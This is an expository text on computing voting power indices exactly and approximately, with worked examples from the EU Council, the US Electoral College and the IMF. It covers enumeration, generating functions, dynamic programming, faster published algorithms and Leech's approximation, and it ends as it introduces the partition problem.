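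Enumeration computes the index directly from its definition, for any value function:

1. Write each coalition as a string of n bits, with a 1 for each player who is present and a 0 for each who is absent.
2. Evaluate v once for each of the 2^n strings and store the results.
3. For each player i, take every string with a 0 in position i and subtract its value from the value of the string that has a 1 there and is otherwise identical.
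4. Add up each player's differences and divide by 2^(n−1).

For the three firms, the stored values are:

| String | 000 | 100 | 010 | 001 | 110 | 101 | 011 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 36 | 24 | 120 |

Firm 2 is the middle bit. Its differences are 0 − 0, 60 − 12, 24 − 0 and 120 − 36, which average 39, as before. A computer finds each pair quickly because each string, read as a binary number, can give the position where its value is stored.

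The calculation takes 8 evaluations and 3 × 4 = 12 differences. Each value is needed for every player, so a program that didn't store the values would need 24 evaluations. In general, enumeration takes 2^n evaluations and n × 2^(n−1) differences. For the Council, that means 134,217,728 evaluations and 1,811,939,328 differences. Each evaluation only counts the countries in a coalition, adds up their populations and compares both totals with the thresholds.

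If memory is limited, the program can keep one running total per player instead of storing the values. For each coalition S, it adds v(S) to the totals of the players in S and subtracts it from the totals of the others. At the end it divides each total by 2^(n−1), as before. In *Generating functions partitioning algorithm for computing power indices in weighted voting games*, Meglicki (2010) describes this basic method as taking time proportional to n × 2^n but memory proportional only to n.

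The running totals also show how little the Council's exception matters. When a losing coalition becomes a winning one, each member's total rises by 1 and everyone else's falls by 1. The exception makes 20 losing coalitions win. Malta belongs to all 20, so it gains 20 swings, while Germany belongs to only two, so it loses 16. The program then divides each total by 67,108,864, so both changes have a tiny effect.

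A program with enough memory can also do less arithmetic. Once it has firm 3's total, it no longer needs to distinguish coalitions that differ only in firm 3, so it can add their values in pairs. It calculates firm 2's total from the resulting four values, then adds those in pairs to get two values for firm 1. This reduces the number of differences from 12 to 7. For the Council, the number falls from 1.8 billion to 134 million, but the program must also do about as many additions. The number of evaluations stays the same.

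An extra player doubles the number of evaluations because every existing coalition can form with or without the new player. The Council had 268,435,456 coalitions before the UK left and has half as many now. Kovács and colleagues also consider the entry of six Western Balkan countries, which would raise the number to 8.6 billion, 64 times the present figure. If Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia followed, the 36 members would form 68.7 billion coalitions, 512 times as many as today.

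### Why the limit is about twenty players

Twenty players form 1,048,576 coalitions. Whether a million evaluations is a lot depends on how long each one takes. The table gives the time for all the evaluations, done one after another:

| Players | Coalitions | A billionth of a second each | A microsecond each | A second each | A minute each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | a microsecond | a millisecond | 17 minutes | 17 hours |
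| 20 | 1,048,576 | a millisecond | 1 second | 12 days | 2 years |
| 27 | 134 million | 0.13 seconds | 2 minutes | 4 years | 255 years |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 1 second | 18 minutes | 34 years | 2,000 years |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes | 13 days | 35,000 years | 2 million years |
| 51 | 2.3 × 10^15 | 26 days | 71 years | 71 million years | 4 billion years |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 36 years | 36,000 years | 36 billion years | 2 trillion years |

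If evaluating a coalition takes about a second, as a simulation might, 20 players is a reasonable rule of thumb for the limit. Evaluating every coalition takes 12 days for 20 players, which is slow but possible, and over a year for 25. If each evaluation means training a machine-learning model for a minute, even 20 players take two years.

Voting rules are much faster to evaluate, so a program can list every coalition for well over twenty players. If it orders the coalitions so that each differs from the last by one member, it can update the total population with one addition or subtraction. At a billion evaluations a second, the Council takes about an eighth of a second. The 51 players of the Electoral College would take 26 days, though counting coalitions by weight makes listing them unnecessary. These times exclude computing the differences, which can take longer than the evaluations for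 such a simple rule.

Faster computers don't raise the limit by much. Because 2^10 is about 1,000, making each evaluation a thousand times faster, or using a thousand computers instead of one, allows only ten more players in the same time. In a day, one computer can evaluate every coalition of 16 players if each evaluation takes a second, 26 players if it takes a millisecond, 36 if it takes a microsecond, and 46 if it takes a nanosecond.

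Repeating the calculation for many rules also increases the computing time. Petróczy and Csató varied the Council's population threshold from 51 to 80 per cent and the required number of countries from 11 to 20, which gives 300 rules in whole percentages. Listing the coalitions for all of them would take 40 billion evaluations, or 11 hours at a microsecond each.

### Why an exact method cannot skip a coalition

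For an arbitrary value function, no method can find the exact index without evaluating every coalition. A player's Banzhaf value is the average value of the coalitions with the player minus the average value of those without. Every coalition therefore appears exactly once in every player's formula, with a nonzero coefficient of 1/2^(n−1) if it contains the player and −1/2^(n−1) if it does not.

Suppose a method evaluates every coalition except one, T, and then returns the players' Banzhaf values. Consider a second game that is identical except that v(T) is larger by some amount d. The method uses the same numbers in both games, so it returns the same answer. But increasing v(T) by d raises the Banzhaf value of every player in T by d/2^(n−1) and lowers everyone else's by the same amount, so the method must be wrong in at least one of the two games.

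In the three-firm example, suppose nobody has worked out what firms 2 and 3 would earn together. The Banzhaf values are 51, 39 and 27 if they would earn 24, and 49, 41 and 29 if they would earn 32. The other seven profits don't determine which is right.

*Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) likewise says that an exact calculation for general value functions has to evaluate every subset of the players. We can skip only the empty coalition, and only if we already know that its value is 0. Using earlier results to choose which coalition to evaluate next doesn't help, because those results are the same in both games. Calculating only one player's value doesn't help either, because every coalition appears in that player's formula. The same argument applies to the Shapley value, whose coefficients depend on the size of the coalition but are never zero. The argument doesn't rule out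 estimates from a sample of coalitions.

Simple games need a separate proof because some evaluations are redundant. For example, if AB wins, ABC must win too. In a 20-player game where every coalition of 11 or more wins and every coalition of nine or fewer loses, each coalition of exactly ten can win or lose independently of the others. Every combination of these outcomes gives a simple game, because adding a player to a coalition of ten gives a winning coalition of 11.

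An exact method has to evaluate all 184,756 coalitions of ten, because every player's index depends on whether each coalition wins or loses. If a coalition wins rather than loses, each of its members has one more swing and each of the other players has one fewer.

Coalitions of exactly 10 members make up 17.6 per cent of all coalitions of 20 players. For any even number of players n, the share with n/2 members is the chance that n coin tosses split evenly, which is roughly √(2/(πn)), the same formula as in Penrose's square-root law. This share shrinks so slowly that each extra player still nearly doubles the number of necessary evaluations. With 27 players, we can leave the 20,058,300 13-member coalitions undecided.

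Neither proof relies on an unproved conjecture or on any assumption about how computers work. The known hardness results for weighted voting games are conditional. Meglicki notes that computing the Banzhaf indices of such a game is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. This rules out a fast method only if some of those counting problems have none, which nobody has proved.

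### When the rule is known

The proofs rely on two possible games that agree on every coalition except T. If we know enough about how v works, only one game may fit the values of the other coalitions. Suppose 27 firms earn profits alone and extra profits in pairs, and we know that larger groups add nothing further. Evaluating the 27 single firms and the 351 pairs then determines the profit of all 134 million coalitions. On the Security Council, only the numbers of permanent and rotating members in a coalition matter, so evaluating one coalition for each of the 6 × 11 = 66 combinations covers all 32,768 coalitions.

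In the EU Council, the countries' populations and the voting thresholds determine which coalitions win. Kurz and Napel, in *Dimension of the Lisbon voting rules in the EU Council* (2015), counted 30,340,718 winning coalitions when the Council had 28 members. The 8,248,125 that would lose if any member left the coalition determine all the others. Because replacing a country with a more populous one never turns a win into a loss, a list of 60,607 coalitions is enough to determine the rest.

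Kovács and colleagues used the structure of the rule differently, by representing it as a binary decision diagram. This method adds one country at a time and merges partial coalitions that the remaining countries would affect in the same way. Another method splits the players into two halves and matches the total weights of coalitions from each half. For a weighted voting game, this reduces the 2^n in the running time to 2^(n/2). In *Combinatorial and computational aspects of multiple weighted voting games*, however, Aziz, Paterson and Leech consider the method unsuitable for rules that combine several such games, as the Council's does.

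Researchers often round populations to make the calculation easier. Petróczy and Csató, for example, rounded them to the nearest 10,000. Kurz and Napel warn that rounding changes which coalitions win, so the result is exact only for a slightly different rule. The effect on the indices may be tiny, but enumeration avoids the problem because it works equally well with exact populations. Enumeration can also include the exception for blocking groups with one more check per coalition.

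That exception makes the rule much harder to describe, even though it hardly affects the indices. Without it, two weighted voting games would be enough, one for the number of countries and one for population, and a coalition would have to win both. *Determining the dimension of the EU Council voting rule* (2026) finds that the full rule, with the 28 members and populations of 2014, requires eight such games, although only ten coalitions won because of the exception.

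## The 51-player Electoral College, computed exactly without listing coalitions

The 51 players of the Electoral College form 2^51 coalitions, or about 2.25 quadrillion. Listing them at a billion a second would take 26 days, and computers of the early 1960s were far slower than that. Yet Mann and Shapley (1962), in *Values of Large Games, VI*, calculated the exact power index of every state for the RAND Corporation. They could do this because the Electoral College has only 538 votes. The coalitions can therefore have at most 539 different vote totals, from 0 to 538, and the calculation requires only the number of coalitions with each total.

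### Sampling the orders

At first, Irwin Mann and Lloyd Shapley estimated each state's Shapley–Shubik index by random sampling, in the 1960 RAND memorandum *Values of Large Games, IV*. The index is the share of joining orders in which a state is pivotal, and 51 states can join in about 1.6 × 10^66 orders. With a random sample of a million independent orders, the estimate for a state with three electoral votes would typically be off by about 1.4 per cent. Halving that error would take four million orders, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

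Matsui and Matsui describe how the two generated many orders from each random shuffle. They picked one state, shuffled the other 50 and formed all 50 rotations of the shuffled line by repeatedly moving the front state to the back. They inserted the chosen state at each of the 51 positions in every rotation, so one shuffle produced 2,550 orders. A large state such as California comes early in some of these orders and late in others, so the estimate depends less on chance.

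Sampling can be accurate but much slower than exact computation. Mark Livingston reports on his web page *Banzhaf Power Index* that he spent almost 25 hours of computation drawing 4.29 billion random coalitions for the Electoral College of the 1990s. He found that a Californian had 3.344 times the voting power of a Montanan, which matches the exact ratio to three decimal places. A mailing-list post, *Re Banzhaf myth*, replied that an exact program gave the result in under a second.

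Livingston also quotes Banzhaf as saying that Shapley and Mann did one of the two versions of his Electoral College calculation. Livingston assumed that they used random sampling. This seems unlikely, because Shapley and Mann had an exact method by 1962, and *One Man, 3.312 Votes* didn't appear until 1968.

### Votes as exponents

To find A's swings in the game [6; 4, 3, 2, 1], we need to know how many votes B, C and D can hold together. They have three, two and one. We write a factor for each of them, with the player's votes as the exponent of x, and multiply:

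> (1 + x³)(1 + x²)(1 + x) = 1 + x + x² + 2x³ + x⁴ + x⁵ + x⁶

We multiply out the left side by choosing either the 1 or the power of x from each factor, in every possible way. Choosing the 1 leaves that player out of the coalition, and choosing the power of x puts the player in. Exponents add when we multiply powers, so each set of choices gives x raised to the coalition's total votes. The term 2x³ means that two coalitions, B alone and C with D, have three votes each. We never give x a value, because it only keeps the totals separate. Mathematicians call such a polynomial a generating function.

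A has a swing when the others hold at least 6 − 4 = 2 votes and at most 5. The coefficients of x², x³, x⁴ and x⁵ are 1, 2, 1 and 1, which add up to A's 5 swings. For D, the product is

> (1 + x⁴)(1 + x³)(1 + x²) = 1 + x² + x³ + x⁴ + x⁵ + x⁶ + x⁷ + x⁹

D's single vote matters only when the others hold exactly five, and the coefficient of x⁵ is 1, so D has 1 swing. The general rule is:

> Swings of player i = the sum of the coefficients of x^(q−wi) to x^(q−1) in the product of (1 + x^wj) over all other players j

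In *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, Kakimura and Terai (2025) credit this approach to David Cantor, whose idea Mann and Shapley used for the Shapley–Shubik index. Steven Brams and Paul Affuso gave the simpler version for the Banzhaf index in 1976.

The polynomial sometimes reveals a dummy at a glance. *Voting power (2)*, a blog post with short programs for both indices, works out the case of Luxembourg, the dummy in the Council of Ministers of 1958. The product for the other five members is

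> (1 + x⁴)³(1 + x²)² = 1 + 2x² + 4x⁴ + 6x⁶ + 6x⁸ + 6x¹⁰ + 4x¹² + 2x¹⁴ + x¹⁶

Luxembourg's swings are the coefficient of x¹¹, which is zero.

### The same count as a table

A computer can multiply these factors by storing the number of coalitions with each vote total and updating this list each time it adds a player. A new player with w votes either stays out of a coalition, which leaves the total unchanged, or joins, which raises it by w. The new number of coalitions with t votes is therefore the old number with t votes plus the old number with t − w. Programmers call this dynamic programming, which means solving a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. In *Computing Power Indices for Weighted Voting Games via Dynamic Programming*, Staudacher, Kóczy and colleagues (2021) start from the same rule to calculate a dozen power indices.

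For player i, the program is:

```
count[0] = 1
count[1], ..., count[q-1] = 0
for each player j other than i:
    for t = q-1 down to w[j]:
        count[t] = count[t] + count[t - w[j]]
swings of i = count[q - w[i]] + ... + count[q-1]
```

The list stops at q − 1 because player i can't have a swing by joining a coalition that already wins. The inner loop has to run from high totals to low ones. If it ran upwards, it would add player j to a coalition, then reach that coalition again further up the list and add j a second time.

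For A in the four-player game, the list develops like this:

| Players added so far | 0 votes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (3 votes) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C (2 votes) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C and D (1 vote) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The last row contains the coefficients of the first polynomial, up to x⁵.

Each of the other n − 1 players requires at most q additions, so computing one player's index takes time proportional to nq, written O(nq). The program stores only q numbers. Repeating the computation for each player gives all n indices in O(n²q) time. For the Electoral College, where q is 270, that means about 660,000 additions and 270 stored numbers.

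Players with equal votes have equal indices, which saves more work. In the 1990s the 51 players had only 21 different numbers of electoral votes, so 21 lists were enough. Matsui and Matsui also add all the players with the same number of votes to the list at once. For example, eight players had three votes each, and a coalition can include none of them in one way, one in eight ways, two in 28 ways, and so on.

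### Why the Shapley–Shubik index costs more

The entry for three votes in the last row of the table includes both B alone and the pair C and D. Combining them works for the Banzhaf index, but the Shapley weights depend on coalition size, so a program for the Shapley–Shubik index has to count coalitions of each size separately.

In the game [6; 4, 3, 1, 1, 1], which Staudacher and colleagues use as an example, the player with four votes has 11 swings:

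| Players already in the coalition | Swings | Shapley weight per swing | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/30 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/20 | 0.20 |
| Total | 11 | | 0.45 |

We can count the player's 11 swings from a list of totals and compute its absolute Banzhaf index, 11/16, but we can't see from the list that six of those swings have a smaller weight than the rest in the Shapley–Shubik index. The player's Shapley–Shubik index is 0.45, and its normalized Banzhaf index is 11/25, or 0.44.

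The solution is to add a second variable, y, whose exponent is the number of members. Each player's factor becomes (1 + yx^w), and a term such as 3y²x⁴ means that three coalitions have two members and four votes. The list becomes a table with a row for each coalition size and a column for each vote total. For the Electoral College, the table has up to 51 × 270 = 13,770 entries instead of 270. Memory and time grow by a factor of up to n, so calculating one player's index takes O(n²q) time.

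*Voting power (4)*, a later post on the same blog, reports that a laptop computed the exact Shapley–Shubik index for all 51 players in 0.72 seconds, using the electoral votes of the 2010s.

### What the states' indices were

Matsui and Matsui report the results for the electoral votes used in the 1996 election. A program using dynamic programming computed these results in "a few minutes" on a common workstation of the time. The table gives their indices for seven states, with the normalized Banzhaf indices added.

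| State | Electoral votes | Share of votes (%) | Absolute Banzhaf | Normalized Banzhaf (%) | Shapley–Shubik (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 54 | 10.04 | 0.4665 | 11.14 | 10.81 |
| New York | 33 | 6.13 | 0.2596 | 6.20 | 6.30 |
| Texas | 32 | 5.95 | 0.2512 | 6.00 | 6.09 |
| Florida | 25 | 4.65 | 0.1939 | 4.63 | 4.69 |
| Michigan | 18 | 3.35 | 0.1384 | 3.30 | 3.33 |
| Massachusetts | 12 | 2.23 | 0.0918 | 2.19 | 2.20 |
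| Alaska | 3 | 0.56 | 0.0229 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

If every state tossed a coin, California would decide the election in almost half of all cases, and Alaska in one in 44. California had 18 times as many votes as Alaska, but 20.4 times the power by the Banzhaf index and 20.0 times by the Shapley–Shubik index.

On the UN Security Council, the vetoes made the corresponding ratios very different, about 10 and 105. In the Electoral College no state has a veto. Even California can change the outcome only when the other states are fairly evenly divided, and the two indices treat those cases similarly. The Deegan–Packel index differs from both because it counts only winning coalitions that would lose if any member left, and it gives California just 1.1 times Alaska's power. There are over 51 trillion such coalitions, so computing this index also requires counting them without listing them.

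Mann and Shapley had found a "systematic bias in favor of the larger states", and the figures for the 1990s show the same bias. The seven largest states had a larger share of the power than of the votes by the Shapley–Shubik index, but only California, New York and Texas did by the normalized Banzhaf index.

California gains the most because its large bloc makes every other state less likely to be decisive. A state with w votes can change the outcome if the others' total for one side falls in a range w votes wide, centred almost exactly on an even split. For Alaska, the others include California, whose 54 votes all go to one side, so the remaining states have to offset them for the result to be close. For California, the largest bloc among the others is only 33 votes. California's absolute index is therefore 0.0086 per vote, while Alaska's is 0.0076.

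Miller (2011), in *Banzhaf voting power, random elections, and the Electoral College winner's advantage*, calculates what would happen if each state lost the two electoral votes it has regardless of population. California would have 52 of 436 votes, and its absolute index would rise from 0.466 to 0.506. Alaska would have one vote, and its index would fall from 0.0229 to 0.0084. The ratio of California's index to Alaska's would grow from 20 to 60. If all 51 players had equal votes, each would have an index of 0.112.

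Exact figures can also expose errors in a simulation, and Miller wrote his article mainly to check one by another team. Riggs and colleagues had simulated a million elections in which each state voted by coin toss, and California backed the winner in 729,545 of them. A player's chance of being on the winning side is 1/2 plus half its absolute index, so the expected number was 733,227. The gap is about eight times the typical sampling error. Miller traced it to 7,630 elections that ended in a 269–269 tie, which the simulation had not counted as a win for any state. Counting each tie as half a win for every state brings California to 733,360, which is well within the sampling error of the expected number.

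The expected number of ties, 7,621 in a million, comes from a single entry in the list for all 51 players. That entry is the number of coalitions with exactly 269 votes, about 17 trillion.

### After the 2020 census

California again has 54 votes for the elections of 2024 and 2028, and six states and the District of Columbia have three each, according to USAFacts. Texas has changed the most since the 1990s and now has 40 votes (CBS News, 2024). Its absolute Banzhaf index has risen from 0.251 to about 0.318. California's has fallen to about 0.461, because Texas can now push the total further from an even split. A three-vote state such as Alaska has an index of about 0.0227, so California still has 20 times as much power.

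These three current figures are approximations. The calculation treats the smaller states' total votes as a bell curve, with corrections for its shape, and accounts for California's bloc separately. For the 1990s, the same method matches the exact indices of California and Alaska to four decimal places.

### Taking one player out of the list

The program above builds a new list for each player, although any two lists differ only in which player is left out. Uno (2003), in *Efficient Computation of Power Indices for Weighted Majority Games*, reduced the time to compute all players' Banzhaf indices from O(n²q) to O(nq), and their Shapley–Shubik indices from O(n³q) to O(n²q).

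Staudacher and colleagues explain how to do this with subtraction. The program builds one list that includes every player. To remove player i, it uses the fact that a coalition with t votes either excludes i or consists of i and a coalition of the others with t − wi votes. So

> number without i at t votes = number in the full list at t votes − number without i at t − wi votes

The program starts at zero votes and works upwards, so it always knows the last number already. In the game [6; 4, 3, 2, 1], this gives:

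| | 0 votes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four players | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Without A (4 votes) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Without D (1 vote) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At four votes, for example, the full list has two coalitions, A alone and B with D. Subtracting the one coalition without A that has zero votes leaves one. The row without A matches the last row of the earlier table, and its entries from two to five votes again add up to 5 swings. For all 51 players in the Electoral College, this method takes about 27,000 additions and subtractions, compared with 660,000 before.

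Sascha Kurz found a way to speed up the computation further when the quota is high. If a proposal needs 80 per cent of the votes, winning totals occupy only the top fifth of the range, so it is quicker to start from the coalition of all players and count downwards. This makes the list about a quarter as long, but in the Electoral College it would shorten the list only from 270 entries to 269.

### Dividing by (1 + x^w)

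In November 2025, Naonori Kakimura and Yoshihiko Terai of Keio University reduced the time to compute all players' Banzhaf indices to O(n + q log q). They also remove each player from a full list, but without writing out the remaining list. They divide swings by 2^n, so their index is half the absolute Banzhaf index used here.

In terms of polynomials, the full list is the product of everyone's factors, so removing a player with w votes means dividing by (1 + x^w). Division by this factor is the same as multiplication by an endless alternating series:

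> 1/(1 + x^w) = 1 − x^w + x^(2w) − x^(3w) + ...

We can check this by multiplying the series by (1 + x^w), which cancels every term except the 1. The series is infinite, but only the about q/w terms with exponents below q matter.

Kakimura and Terai first turn the full list into running totals. Let R(t) be the number of coalitions with at most t votes. The number of these that exclude player i is R(t) − R(t − w) + R(t − 2w) − ..., with the signs alternating as in the series. Player i's swings are the coalitions without i that have at most q − 1 votes, minus those that have at most q − 1 − w. Combining the two series gives

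> Swings of player i = R(q−1) − 2R(q−1−w) + 2R(q−1−2w) − 2R(q−1−3w) + ...

where the sum stops before the number in brackets becomes negative. In the four-player game, the full list 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 has the running totals 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9. For A, whose weight is 4, the formula gives R(5) − 2R(1) = 9 − 4 = 5. For D, whose weight is 1, it gives 9 − 14 + 10 − 6 + 4 − 2 = 1.

Players with large weights now take very little work. California's swings require five running totals, and a three-vote state's require 90. The 21 different weights of the 1990s require 581 running totals altogether. In the worst case, every weight from 1 to q − 1 occurs, and the number of running totals is roughly q + q/2 + q/3 + ..., which grows in proportion to q log q.

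Building the full list one player at a time would still take O(nq), so Kakimura and Terai replace that step too. They use a technique that Ce Jin and Hongxun Wu published in 2019 for a related problem, finding a set of numbers that add up to a given total. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the logarithm of each factor is another short series:

> log(1 + x^w) = x^w − x^(2w)/2 + x^(3w)/3 − ...

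The program adds up these series for all the players and then exponentiates the sum to recover the product. This requires multiplying long polynomials, which the fast Fourier transform does in O(q log q) steps instead of the q² that ordinary multiplication takes. A faster transform speeds up this part but not the alternating sums, which can also take about q log q steps.

The gain is large only when there are many players. With a thousand players and a quota of a million, nq is a billion, while q log q is about 20 million with base-2 logarithms. The older methods took under a second for the Electoral College, so the new one makes no practical difference. For the Shapley–Shubik index, which requires the sizes of coalitions, Kakimura and Terai's algorithm takes O(nq log q) time, compared with O(n²q) for Uno's.

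All these running times treat each addition as one step, however long the numbers are. This is reasonable for 51 states, because no entry in the list can exceed 2^51 and a modern processor adds numbers that size in one operation. With thousands of players, the entries can have thousands of binary digits, and Kakimura and Terai note that the true running time may then be up to n times longer. They suggest repeating the calculation many times with small numbers instead. Each run keeps only the remainders after division by a different prime, and together the remainders determine the exact answer.

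The quota's effect is harder to avoid, since every version of the method stores a list whose length depends on the quota. With 51 players and 538 votes, the list is tiny. If the same 51 players had ten-digit weights, it could need more than a hundred billion entries.

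## The IMF and games with very large voting weights

The exact method for the Electoral College stores one number for each vote total below the quota, 270 in all. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has 191 members and about five million votes, so its list would be much longer, but it would still fit on an ordinary computer. Each extra digit in the members' votes would make the list ten times as long, however, and no known method is fast for every weighted voting game with many players and weights with many digits.

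### Votes for money

Each member pays the IMF a subscription that depends on the size of its economy. The IMF calls this subscription a quota, but here "quota" still means the number of votes that a proposal needs. Each member has the same small number of basic votes, plus one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs, the IMF's unit of account) of its subscription. The IMF lists the US subscription as SDR 82,994.2 million, which gives the United States 829,942 votes on top of its basic votes.

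Including its basic votes, the United States had 831,394 of the 5,041,052 votes in April 2025, or 16.49 per cent, according to the IMF's *Annual Report 2025 Appendices* (2025). Japan had 309,657, China 306,281, Germany 267,796 and Tuvalu 1,477.

Each country appoints a governor, and the Board of Governors makes most decisions by a simple majority of votes. Some important decisions need 85 per cent, so the United States can block them alone. In *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund*, Leech (2002) calculated the governors' normalized Banzhaf indices under both rules for 1999, when the board had 178 members.

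| Member | Share of votes, 1999 (%) | Share of power, simple majority (%) | Share of power, 85% rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.55 | 25.40 | 3.57 |
| Japan | 6.30 | 5.55 | 3.57 |
| Germany | 6.15 | 5.44 | 3.56 |
| France | 5.08 | 4.56 | 3.54 |
| Netherlands | 2.45 | 2.23 | 2.80 |
| China | 2.22 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

For ordinary decisions, the United States had much more power than its 17.55 per cent of the votes suggests, and the other large members had slightly less. As with California, this is because every other member faced the American bloc and none had enough votes to offset it. The absolute index of the United States was 0.76, so it would have decided about three-quarters of ordinary votes if every country had voted by tossing a coin. Its Shapley–Shubik index was 0.21. With the votes of April 2025, Leech's method gives the United States an absolute Banzhaf index of about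 0.74 and a normalized index of about 23 per cent.

These figures assume that the other countries vote independently. The 27 members of the European Union together hold 25.5 per cent of the votes today. If they always voted as a bloc, the bloc's absolute index would be about 0.77 and the United States' index would fall to about 0.23.

The governors rarely hold contested votes, because the IMF prefers to decide by consensus. Leech replies that countries bargain knowing who would win a vote. That is a reason to study the voting rules, but it doesn't show that a country's influence in the bargaining is proportional to its Banzhaf index.

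### Keynes and the American veto

The last column of the table looks odd, since the United States has a veto under the 85 per cent rule but hardly more power than Japan. Leech used Coleman's measures to explain it. The power of the body to act is the share of all coalitions that win, and it collapses as the quota rises:

| Votes required (%) | Share of coalitions that win | Absolute index, United States | Absolute index, Japan |
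|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.764 | 0.167 |
| 60 | 0.22 | 0.432 | 0.180 |
| 70 | 0.03 | 0.063 | 0.050 |
| 85 | 0.000012 | 0.000025 | 0.000025 |

Under the 85 per cent rule, only one coalition in 80,000 wins. Most winning coalitions barely reach the quota, so 99.8 per cent of them would lose if Japan left, and all of them would lose if the United States left.

Leech concludes that the United States would gain influence by giving up its veto and accepting simple majorities for all decisions. He cites in support John Maynard Keynes, who led the British side in the negotiations that created the IMF. The Americans wanted a four-fifths majority for major decisions. Keynes warned in 1943 that this rule would block changes the United States wanted as much as it would protect it from changes it disliked.

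Keynes's point is sound, but the equality between Japan and the United States comes from the index's assumption that members vote by coin toss. The governors do reach the required 85 per cent, as they did in December 2023 when they approved an increase in subscriptions. If every member voted yes with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, the United States would decide the outcome about 92 per cent of the time and Japan about 27 per cent, so the index undervalues a veto here, as it does in Ontario County.

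Leech also worked backwards from power to votes. He started from a set of weights, calculated the indices, and gave more weight to each member whose index was below its target and less to each member above it:

> new weight = old weight + λ × (target index − current index), where λ is a small positive number

He repeated this until the indices matched the targets. To have 17.55 per cent of the power over ordinary decisions, the United States would have needed 14.06 per cent of the votes. To have the same share of power over decisions that require an 85 per cent majority, it would have needed 69.78 per cent of the votes. No single set of weights can therefore give the intended shares of power under both rules.

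### Large members one by one, small members together

The 178 members of 1999 form about 4 × 10^53 coalitions, so Leech could not list them. He started from a 1970s approximation by Guillermo Owen. Like the formula behind the Jagiellonian Compromise, it treats the votes in favour as a bell curve, with an average of half the total votes and a standard deviation of half the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A member's absolute index is then the area under the curve over the totals that the member can turn into a win.

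Leech (2002), in *Computing Power Indices for Large Voting Games*, shows that Owen's method works well for the United States but overstates Japan's absolute index by 35 per cent. Japan can decide a vote only when the other members are almost evenly split. The American vote shifts their total almost nine percentage points to one side of the middle or the other, so the distribution of that total has two overlapping humps. Owen's method approximates it with a single curve, which peaks where the true distribution dips.

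Leech's solution is to list the coalitions of the few largest members and use the bell curve only for the rest. To find a large member's absolute index, a program does the following:

1. It lists every coalition S of the other large members.
2. For each S, it subtracts the votes of S from the quota to find how many votes are still missing.
3. It uses the bell curve to find the probability that the small members supply fewer votes than are missing, but enough for the large member to make up the difference.
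4. It averages these probabilities over all the coalitions S.

In symbols, the probability in step 3 is

> Φ((q − w(S) − μ)/σ) − Φ((q − w(S) − wi − μ)/σ)

Here w(S) is the number of votes in S, μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the small members' total, and Φ(z) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z. For a small member, the program lists the coalitions of all the large members and leaves that small member out when computing μ and σ.

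When m members are treated as large, the amount of computation is proportional to 2^m but grows only linearly with the number of small members. Owen's method is the case m = 0. The table shows the percentage errors in the IMF indices, measured against a calculation with m = 15.

| Index | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, absolute | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.1 | +0.01 |
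| Japan, absolute | +35.1 | −3.5 | −0.4 | −0.04 |
| Marshall Islands, absolute | +27.4 | −3.3 | −0.2 | −0.02 |
| United States, normalized | −17.3 | +3.3 | +0.2 | +0.03 |

Treating the United States separately removes most of the error. Owen's method gets the American absolute index almost right but overstates every other member's, so it understates the American share of power. The Shapley–Shubik index is much less sensitive, with errors below 2 per cent even at m = 0.

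Leech's second example has 100 players and a few very large weights, the largest with 29 per cent of the votes. For the player with the sixth-largest weight, the error in the absolute index was 25 per cent with Owen's method, 14 per cent with three large players listed, 23 per cent with four, and 0.5 per cent with eight. Listing more players can increase the error before reducing it, so a user who stopped as soon as two successive answers looked similar could be misled.

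### How long an exact list would be

Leech says the exact method of Mann and Shapley is usually considered better suited to small games. For the IMF, however, it needs only enough time and a modest amount of memory. A majority of 5,041,052 votes is 2,520,527, so the list has that many entries. Each entry could be as large as 2^191 and so needs 24 bytes, which brings the whole list to about 60 megabytes.

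Building the list for all 191 members takes about 480 million additions, and removing each member by subtraction takes about 480 million more operations. A modern laptop can complete both stages in seconds or minutes. Kakimura and Terai's method, division by (1 + x^w), reduces the second stage to fewer than 330,000 running totals, because no member requires more than the 1,707 required for Tuvalu.

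The list would have been shorter in 1999. Each member then had 250 basic votes, and these made up 2.1 per cent of all votes, so the total was about 2.1 million. Computers of the time could handle a list of about a million entries, so Leech's approximation was convenient but not necessary.

*IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota* (Yaregal, 2026) reported that members had until 15 November 2026 to consent to a 50 per cent increase in subscriptions. The increase would make the list about 50 per cent longer.

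A change of units would increase the memory needed far more. If the IMF gave one vote for every SDR instead of every 100,000, and subscriptions were not round numbers, the balance of power would hardly change. But there would be about 476 billion votes, and the list would need 238 billion entries and nearly six terabytes of memory. If the IMF counted hundredths of an SDR, the list would need a hundred times as much memory.

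The running time is therefore only pseudo-polynomial, meaning that it is polynomial in the size of the weights but exponential in their number of digits. Adding a digit to each of the 191 weights adds only 191 digits to the input but makes the list ten times as long. Rounding the votes would shorten the list but would also change which coalitions win.

### Dummies and the partition problem

There is strong evidence that no cleverer method can avoid this slowdown as the weights get longer. The evidence is based on the partition problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a given set of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum.

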